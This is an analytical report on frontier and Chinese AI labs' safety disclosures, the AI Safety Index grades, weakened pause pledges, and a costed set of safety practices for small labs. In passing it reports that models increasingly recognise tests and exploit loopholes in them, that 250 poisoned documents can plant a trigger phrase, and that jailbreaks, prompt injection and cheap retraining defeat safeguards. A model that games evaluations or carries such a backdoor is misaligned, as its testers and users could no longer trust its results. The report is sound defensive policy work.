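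The outside tests are a poor guide to a lab's own safety efforts, because anyone can download open weights and test them. Neo Research, the small Singapore lab whose study The Next Web covered, didn't need Moonshot's or DeepSeek's permission to test their models. xAI, by contrast, decides who gets a version of Grok without safeguards.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public evidence up to 3 June and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It then averaged the reviewers' grades in each area and averaged the six areas.

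| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
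| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety covers preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. The current harms area covers benchmark results, privacy, real incidents and military work, and depends least on what a company writes about itself. Z.ai and Alibaba came closest to the leaders in this area, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

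The index as a whole measures disclosure more than safety work. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official documents are truthful. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. They may do more safety work, but the survey also let them supply evidence that the others lacked, and answering it was one of the indicators. The advantage probably wasn't large, because Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which didn't, are only 0.01 points apart. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

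The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, but a lab can test its models carefully without endorsing that call.

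Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to one indicator, which measures whether a company stops people from removing its safeguards through fine-tuning, because nobody can do that for published weights. But Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish weights, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Mistral could also have published a framework or answered the survey without changing its business model.

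### The count of Chinese releases

For *Beijing will not pace the frontier* (October 2026), SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for every model that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Four are large companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) and five are start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun).

| | Releases | With a published safety result | Share |
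|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Large companies | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

Only nine releases had a safety test result published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Another 13 had some disclosure but no result that they could match to a specific model.

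The percentages depend heavily on how one counts variants. Suppose a large company releases a model in eight sizes, each in two versions, and publishes safety results for only one version of the largest. If every variant counts as a release, its rate is 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. A start-up that releases one model and publishes results from the same tests scores 100 per cent. Large companies with many small models will therefore look worse than start-ups that test no more than they do.

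The count includes models from 2021 and 2022, before publishing safety results was common anywhere, and stops before Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek. It covers no American companies, so there is no equivalent American figure to compare with the 3.6 per cent. It also treats a brief test of refusals as equal to a thorough test of whether a model will help with weapons.

Despite these problems, the finding that few Chinese releases come with safety results is solid. Even if each safety report covered ten variants on average, the true rate would be only about a third. The difference between start-ups and large companies is much less certain.

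### Whether disclosure rises with money

The richer of the nine companies in the index score higher, but most of that difference comes from the three leaders. Without them, the rich companies (Meta, Alibaba and xAI) average 0.95 and the poorer ones (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 0.56. Also excluding Meta lowers the rich average to 0.76, and Z.ai scores higher than either Alibaba or xAI. The remaining gap of 0.2 points, between two companies and three others, is very weak evidence that money matters.

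The SemiAnalysis count suggests the opposite. In written testimony for a US House committee, Chan says that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, have far less computing power and capital than their American rivals. Yet the start-ups published safety results about three times as often as China's large companies. Even if variants explain the whole difference, there is no sign that the large companies used their money to publish more.

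Testing is also cheap for labs near the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes that tests such as those for hacking infrastructure would cost OpenAI $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. The same sum would be about 4 per cent of Z.ai's yearly research and development budget, a burden roughly 40 times as heavy but still affordable. People at AI labs told the blog's author that most of the burden would come from complexity and staffing.

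Several labs have done expensive things and left out cheap ones, the reverse of what a lab short of money should do. Moonshot used scarce chips to train K3.1 Pro without the security data, but it has no known framework, which would cost about $100,000 to write. Most of these labs also lack bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new general method of getting past its safeguards, so ten top prizes would cost $350,000. The Future of Life Institute found no public programme at Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. xAI has one for ordinary security flaws, but it excludes the model's behaviour.

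The evidence against money as the main explanation is therefore fairly strong for the labs nearest the frontier. It is weaker for the smallest developers, for whom a fixed cost takes up a larger share of the budget, and for laboratory trials with human volunteers, which are still expensive.

### Testing as models got more capable

In 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral each published more about safety with their latest flagship model than with the one before. This public record goes against the expectation that labs catching up will test less as they approach the frontier, since each release gains them more.

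*The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) treats the staged release of GLM-5.3 as one of two major safety moves Z.ai made within little more than a month. The other is what it calls a "billion-dollar interpretability bet". A billion dollars would be more than three times what Z.ai spent on all research and development in the first half of 2026, so the spending must be planned over several years. If Z.ai follows through, it will be the clearest case of a trailing lab spending more on alignment as its models improve.

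Distance from the frontier doesn't explain Z.ai's change, since CAISI put both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about four months behind on cyber tasks. But GLM-5.3 was more dangerous in absolute terms. Moonshot did get closer to the frontier, from 95 days behind at K3's release to 64 at K3.1 Pro's, and it also disclosed more.

This counts against the simplest version of the race argument, but only two or three labs changed course, and in the same months governments tested the labs' models, European enforcement began, and journalists wrote about Chinese hacking tools. Any of these could have made labs more open while competition pushed them to be less open.

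The timing of releases is better evidence of catch-up pressure. Z.ai and Mistral both announced the timing of their weight releases before finishing their testing. Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule, despite worrying government test results four days earlier. All three labs released weights within 23 days of launch.

Leading labs also keep outside testing short. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI added that these tests finished only after its own staff had begun using the model widely. Competition therefore seems to limit testing time across the industry, and the evidence that it affects trailing labs more is weak. Labs could settle the question by publishing the date on which training ended, which would let outsiders see whether testing gets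 shorter when a rival is about to release something.

### Whether followers copy leaders

Second-tier labs have copied the leading labs' release practices faster than their documentation. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing GLM-5, an earlier model. By August, it had university researchers and security firms testing GLM-5.3 and ran a vetted-user programme like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. xAI now tests Grok's abilities with the safeguards removed, which is standard practice at the leading labs.

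Safety frameworks have spread less. Z.ai and Mistral still haven't published the ones they promised in Seoul, although they could have adapted any of a dozen existing documents. Labs evidently copy most easily when they already see a reason to act. GLM-5.3's hacking scores gave Z.ai an immediate problem, and Anthropic had recently shown one way to handle it.

The leaders have also stopped doing some things that followers might copy, so a follower that did everything the leaders do would still have gaps in its safety testing. Anthropic ran trials for Opus 4.6 to measure how much the model helped people with biological tasks, but ran none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has reported no randomised trial of this kind since GPT-5. None of the nine companies in the index has had independent experts check its safety evaluations.

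### The retreat from pause pledges

The leading labs once promised to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped these pledges. It links the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI directly to competitors.

Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own, but now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Its policy also separates the precautions it will take alone from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. When deciding whether to go ahead with a model, the company can consider how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its rivals'. If that comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the decision.

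OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards because of the risk that other developers' models already create. It may do so only if

- the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase,
- it acknowledges the change publicly, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'.

The institute's reviewers say that Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta has backed away from its own.

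The companies still say they could support a pause. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would back one. But they want well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. They argue that a lab that stops alone gives up its position while its rivals keep building the same technology. This is a reasonable argument against a long unilateral pause, but a weaker one against holding back a single dangerous model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in the same spring that it revised its policy.

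One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each lab's precautions depend on its rivals', every lab can wait for another to go first. DeepSeek's short-lived policy and Moonshot's standard for K3.1 Pro have a similar weakness, because in both cases the lab judges a new model by what others have already released.

These clauses are the best direct evidence that competition affects safety policy, since two companies refer to competitors in their safety rules. They also fit the race model, in which a leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks. But the leaders' closest rivals are one another. Nothing in the clauses suggests that pressure from Z.ai or Mistral influenced Anthropic or OpenAI, and the clauses don't show how a trailing lab responds to pressure.

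### National rules

Differences in law explain more of what labs publish than differences in money do. xAI revised its framework just before Californian and European deadlines, and Naver rewrote its own around the parts of South Korean law that apply to it. China's binding rules on AI services cover content, labelling and data, but not frontier risks. Companies that break them can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, and can lose the right to operate. Shanghai and Shenzhen have local rules on high-risk AI, but these don't apply to Z.ai in Beijing or to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang.

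*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an online essay, notes that DeepSeek published V3.2's weights without any documented safety testing. It recommends that Chinese companies test for dangerous capabilities before release and follow published policies. Beijing could require both, and the Chinese labs' record on content rules suggests they would comply.

Rules explain less about how careful a lab is. Z.ai and DeepSeek work under the same national rules and disclose very different amounts. Mistral works under the most detailed law and came last in the index, although it may have told regulators more than it told the public.

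From January 2028, SB 315, an Illinois law, will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own frameworks. No company in the index has voluntarily had an independent check of its safety evaluations, so any change after that date will be easier to attribute to the law.

### Founders' beliefs

Across the group, the evidence that leaders' beliefs affect safety investment is weak. Mistral's chief executive doesn't believe in artificial general intelligence, which may explain the company's silence on loss of control. But xAI got an F despite Elon Musk's warnings about AI, and the institute found that the reassuring public messages from leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't match what the companies did. A founder who rejects a risk probably won't pay for work on it, but accepting the risk doesn't guarantee funding.

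### Open weights as a business

Open weights explain weak safeguards better than they explain missing tests, because a lab benefits less from a good filter when many people run its model elsewhere. Hall (2026) makes the related point in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the spread of these models exposes the limits of safeguards that developers control.

Chinese labs also have reasons beyond their own sales to release their models openly. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that open models let China put cheap AI into factories, logistics networks and robots, which then generate real-world data. A lab that adds restrictions or delays release by several months works against that strategy.

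A developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights, so it has more reason to test the model first. Open weights therefore don't justify releasing a model without dangerous-capability results. xAI also sells access to closed models, yet it scored below Z.ai and Alibaba. A lab's business model is strong evidence of which safeguards it will neglect but weak evidence of how much it will test.

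### Private testing

SemiAnalysis acknowledges that companies may have run tests without publishing them, and DeepSeek probably did. Chinese companies can also register for safety assessments by CAICT, the state research institute, which has opened its first round of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company can take part without publishing anything about its model, in which case neither the index nor the SemiAnalysis count would reflect its participation.

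Private testing could explain much of the silence, but it can't explain bad results in outside tests, such as GLM-5.3 refusing none of Irregular's simulated attacks. The evidence for some private testing is moderate, and strongest at DeepSeek, but outsiders know almost nothing about how thorough it is.

Disclosure could become a less reliable measure of caution. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways China might handle a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. The developer might release it with little interference. The government might give access first to ministries, then to trusted companies, and later, in a limited form, to consumers. Or the model might stay inside labs and ministries, with the public hearing only rumours. In the last case, a Chinese lab would publish less than it does now and get a worse grade, even though far fewer people could misuse its model.

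## Minimum practices a small lab could afford

Most published proposals for managing AI risk assume a large company, a closed model, or both. Some standard recommendations are therefore too expensive for a small lab, and others stop working once it publishes its model's weights.

### What the proposals have in common

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares four earlier proposals for open-weight models. All four recommend filtering harmful material out of the training data, training the model to resist tampering, and supplying filters for its inputs and outputs. Three also recommend testing the model after deliberate tampering, releasing it in stages, and finding ways to trace copies.

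*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by staff at the UK AI Security Institute, rates two measures as the most important: training-data filtering, which lowers the risk, and an audit with full access to the model, which measures the risk. It describes these ratings as best guesses.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adds that a developer should first offer a model as a closed service or to selected users, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient time. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety, and accepts that some models may never be safe to publish.

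*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of outside audit, with the lowest, AAL-1, as the minimum for every frontier developer. It counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the minimum would apply to the labs in this report that are closest to the frontier. METR's template is the main proposal written for small labs, but it suits labs that are years behind the frontier.

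These proposals broadly agree that a lab should test before release, keep the weights private at first and document what it did. They differ on how much outsiders need to see and whether to rule out some open releases.

Few labs had reported doing any of this by late 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open models from that year. The documentation for six models mentioned filtering training data for safety, and for one (OpenAI's gpt-oss) it reported tests after tampering. None of it mentioned a staged release. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five measures specific to open weights. A lab may have done work that it didn't report.

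### A framework that names who decides

A short framework needs to set out its tests and thresholds and name the person who can stop a release. A lab that publishes weights should approve its hosted service and the release of the weights separately, as DeepSeek's short-lived policy required. Writing the framework would cost about $100,000 on the earlier estimate, and less with a free template.

Wording a safety framework well costs nothing extra. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework only 25 per cent for outside vetting of its test methods, partly because it provided for such vetting only "as deemed appropriate". The same framework sensibly saves money by having the lab run cheap preliminary tests first and pay for in-depth ones only if the cheap ones can't rule out a hazardous skill.

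There is little evidence that safety frameworks make models safer, since a company can write one and ignore it. A framework does at least give staff a document to cite when a launch date is close. It has no effect on model weights that are already public.

### Tests with public tools

Inspect is free software from the UK AI Security Institute for testing AI models. It gives a model tasks, lets it use tools such as a command line, and records and scores what the model does. CAISI ran its version of ExploitBench in Inspect, so a small lab can use the same software as a government tester. In June 2026 the UK institute also published parts of the other software behind its evaluations.

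The computing for hacking evaluations is cheap. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task on short hacking tasks that it always solved, and that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.28 on a similar set. Even if $6.12 covers only one attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 70 tasks would cost about $2,100. Ten runs of the simulated network attack would add $460. Tasks that a model fails can use more tokens, but the total would still be small compared with the salary of one person who can interpret the results.

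A lab that releases open weights also has to test what the model can do after someone retrains it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) puts the cost of one retraining attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter language model at about $50. A model with 40 billion active parameters would need about six times as much computing, or about $300 at the same efficiency. Very large models are harder to retrain efficiently, and a serious attempt takes many runs, but a lab could do this testing for tens of thousands of dollars.

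Tests have already influenced releases. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking scores. But a good result doesn't prove that a model is safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A test that includes retraining the model remains informative after the weights are public, though attackers may later find better methods.

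### An outside evaluator before release

In an AAL-1 audit, a small outside team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The team gets API access to several versions of the system, can switch the filters on and off, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000, "with very high uncertainty".

Such a team can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a lab's policies and its documents. It would probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the lab chose to hide. An AAL-2 audit lasts months, costs $1 million or more, and repeats some of the lab's tests to check that the lab ran them as described.

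Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That might mean companies that were within three months of the best model at some point in the past year. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, so Moonshot would qualify despite its budget.

AAL-1 has a gap for open-weight models, because an evaluator with only API access can't retrain them. A lab that is about to publish its weights can fix this by giving them to the evaluator a few weeks early. The lab gives up little secrecy, but the evaluator then has to protect the weights from theft.

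Evidence that early access changes decisions is still weak, since Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule despite worrying government results. Once weights are published, a bad result is useful only for warning people and improving the next model.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it, so this protection doesn't depend on refusals that anyone with the weights can remove.

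O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter for biological hazards. A simple program searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then determined which of the rest to remove.

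The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data for some of them. The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. The biology questions tested knowledge related to biological weapons, which is only part of what someone would need to make one.

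The filter used 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. That share should fall for larger models, because the filter needs the same computing per document regardless of the size of the model being trained. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which comes to $11,500 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues use. Filtering 20 trillion tokens the same way would cost about $420,000.

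A cruder filter removes useful science along with the hazards. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this loss by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, though 1.8 billion parameters is far smaller than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

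Filtering has three important weaknesses:

- **Retraining is still cheap.** Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to retrain a model. In their own experiments, they removed virus data from protein models, which predict how proteins behave. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.
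- **A model can look things up.** O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could answer hazardous questions if someone gave it a paper containing the answer. Adding a second defence helped, but no defence survived retraining and supplied text together.
- **Some skills are hard to separate.** Casper and colleagues point out that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for simple behaviour such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can separate attack skills from defence skills in hacking. Moonshot's experience is discouraging, since K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill.

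The results also vary within a field. On one test, Maiwald and colleagues' filter greatly reduced the largest model's accuracy on retroviruses but barely changed its accuracy on the family that includes influenza. A lab therefore has to test the filtered model on the specific hazards it worries about.

Filtering is still the best of these measures for open weights, because it keeps working on downloaded copies until someone deliberately reverses it. Ordinary retraining on harmless text didn't bring back the filtered knowledge. Filtering therefore protects against careless users and many amateurs, but not against a competent team.

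### Filters on the lab's own service

A lab can download a filter such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard or Mistral's Shieldstral for free and adjust it to the lab's own rules. Running one might raise serving costs by about 6 per cent, judging by Shieldstral's size relative to Mistral Large 4.

In Concordia's tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, guardrails restored much of the safety that jailbreaks had removed. However, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with ten tries could still get hidden malicious instructions past a model's defences about half the time. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) also found a lack of safety benchmarks for models that handle images, which makes it harder for labs to choose a filter for them.

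Once weights are public, these filters protect only the services that install them, so it helps to publish a recommended filter with the model.

### Waiting before publishing the weights

During a waiting period, the lab sells access to the model through its own service, watches how people use it and gives testers time to finish. Özcan and colleagues suggest that labs could also let vetted researchers download the weights of riskier models, as health databases such as UK Biobank do with medical records. Other researchers could work with the model in a closed environment without getting a copy.

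The direct cost is mostly staff time for vetting people and answering their questions. The lab may also lose users to a rival's weights.

AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks, so adding a four-week wait would give defenders 13 to 23 per cent longer to prepare. The lab should announce the release date only after it has seen the test results, so that it can still cancel the release.

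### Incident reports and security

A basic incident system consists of a public contact address, a log, and a rule for who must hear about a serious problem and how soon. Half of one specialist's time to run it would cost $100,000 a year at the same salary. Casper and colleagues describe how outside reports helped in April 2025, when outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

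OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn every copy of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. A lab can still take a faulty open model off the download site, warn the companies that host it and publish a better version. These steps slow the spread of the faulty version but don't stop it.

A lab can start securing its weights by limiting who can copy them, logging access and encrypting stored copies. An assumed budget of $600,000 a year would cover two security engineers ($400,000) plus tools and an outside penetration test ($200,000). Attackers do target such labs, and stole source code and training data from Mistral in May 2026.

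The training data needs protection too. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. A lab that publishes a model's weights doesn't need to guard them against theft, but it still has to protect unreleased models and any test versions without safeguards.

### A budget for a $100 million lab

Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year and makes two major releases, both built on one base model trained on 20 trillion tokens. It spends $15 million a year serving customers, and specialists cost $200,000 each. Most of these assumptions are invented, but the prices for audits, chips and filtering come from the sources above.

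| Practice | What the lab pays for | Yearly cost | Effect once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Three people for two months | $100,000 | None |
| Capability tests | Four specialists, plus $100,000 for computing | $900,000 | Still informative if the tests include retraining |
| Outside evaluator | Two AAL-1 audits | $600,000–1,200,000 | Can only inform users and later releases |
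| Training-data filter | One engineer, plus $420,000 for computing | $620,000 | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Filter on the service | 6% of serving costs | $900,000 | Only where the host installs it |
| Waiting period | Half a specialist to manage early access | $100,000 | None |
| Incident reporting | Half a specialist | $100,000 | Warnings, but no recall |
| Security | Two engineers, tools and a break-in test | $600,000 | Protects only unpublished models |
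| **Total** | | **$3.9–4.5 million** | |

The total is 3.9 to 4.5 per cent of the budget. It pays for about eight full-time staff, but not for new biology tests built by experts or trials that measure whether a model helps people do laboratory work. If a lab's cheap tests suggested a serious biological risk, it would need more money or have to keep the model closed.

The delay depends on which steps can run at the same time. If the lab's own tests and the outside audit run together for three weeks before launch, and the lab then waits four weeks before publishing the weights, each release reaches customers three weeks later and downloaders seven weeks later. With two releases a year, the total delay is 6 weeks for the service and 14 for the weights. Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral already took 11 to 23 days after launch to publish weights, so a lab like them would publish about four to five weeks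 later than it does now.

The lost sales could cost nearly as much as the whole programme. If each new model brought in $500,000 a week more than the old one, a six-week delay would cost $3 million. The lab could save time by giving testers a nearly finished version. But a model can improve a lot in its last weeks of training, as Mistral's did, so the lab would have to repeat the important tests on the final version.

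The budget also depends on the number of releases. A lab with six major versions a year would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million for AAL-1 audits alone. It could limit full audits to new base models and versions with large jumps in ability, and run a short set of tests on everything else.

### Sharing the costs

Free testing by public institutes could save a small lab the most money. If a government institute did the two outside audits for free, the total would fall to about $3.3 million. CAISI and UK AISI already test some second-tier models without charge, though usually after release.

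Labs can also share data filters and tests. Tests cost much more to build than to run. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, data and models, so other labs can build on them. Labs could also use an incident exchange to warn one another about new jailbreaks or faults in a widely used base model. The exchange would be particularly useful for open models, because the original developer can't see most of their use.

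Sharing across borders is harder. Özcan and colleagues point out that national institutes have different priorities. Britain's focuses on frontier risks, for example, while Singapore's seems more interested in how people apply AI. Experts also disagree about thresholds. In two American reports on biological risks from AI, both groups agreed that current systems can't create a biological weapon by themselves, but one group treated the danger as much more urgent.

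The need for secrecy is another obstacle. A good test loses value if its answers leak into training data, and a test of weapons knowledge may itself contain dangerous information. Özcan and colleagues suggest that institutes work with their countries' security agencies and share only general guidance with others. Another compromise is to grant access only on application, which is how the owners of the hazardous biology papers used by O'Brien and colleagues share them.

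Rivalry between the United States and China may be the largest barrier. Moonshot has little reason to give an unreleased model to an institute run by a government that accuses it of copying American models. American officials may not want to give Chinese labs hacking tests that could also be used to train models. Brundage and colleagues think a safety agreement between the two countries may need AAL-4, their highest level of audit, which isn't yet feasible. Sharing between allies is easier, and Britain has made agreements with Germany and Australia.

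A more modest arrangement could work sooner. Institutes could publish the harmless parts of their tests and the software that runs them, and each country could add its own secret questions. The scores wouldn't be fully comparable, but every lab would have a domestic tester using known methods.

### Whether small labs should get a lower standard

One view is that a lab that can't afford full safeguards shouldn't release a dangerous model, because an attack harms its victims just as much when the developer is small. Özcan and colleagues would openly release a model only when there is credible evidence that its developer can manage the risks, and the UK AI Security Institute lists keeping high-risk weights private as a strong defence.

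Supporters of open models reply that a ban would also do harm, because researchers, small companies and defenders would lose access. They can also cite a 2024 American government report which, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights but recommended that the government prepare to act as capabilities grew. Capabilities have since grown a great deal, and by mid-2026 an open model could complete a simulated attack on a company network. The 2024 finding is therefore a weak argument for publishing the strongest hacking models today.

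"Full safeguards" is also a misleading standard for open weights, because no amount of money can make safeguards permanent once others can retrain the model. When tests show a serious danger, rich and poor labs alike can sell access behind filters or give the weights only to vetted users. The rule against publishing a dangerous model can therefore apply to both, and a small lab can follow it without paying for the leaders' whole safety programme.

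The opposite worry is that heavy duties would entrench the leading labs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could take up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000 for some types. These estimates cover AI systems in general and are a poor guide to frontier models. The companies' positions also follow their interests. Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone, favours open ones.

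The worked budget gives the worry some support. About $2.6 million of the total hardly depends on the lab's size. That is 0.03 per cent of a $10 billion budget, 2.6 per cent of a $100 million budget and 26 per cent of a $10 million budget, and the last could be enough to close a company. The best reply is to base the duties on what a model can do, not who made it. A $10 million lab with a weak model could stop after the cheap tests, and public institutes could pay for the audit if a small lab produced a dangerous one. For a lab that spends $100 million and competes near the frontier, 4 or 5 per cent of its budget is a real burden but is unlikely to put it out of business.

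The third worry is that labs will treat the minimum as all they need to do, as Naver may have done when it dropped its loss-of-control tests. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

Minimum practices can still raise the average, because most second-tier labs fall well short of them. Whoever sets the minimum can also make labs less likely to stop there. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when the model or its safeguards change, and that the required level of assurance rise with the stakes. A lab could apply the same idea to itself by stating in its framework which test result would oblige it to buy a deeper audit, commission biology experts or keep the weights private.
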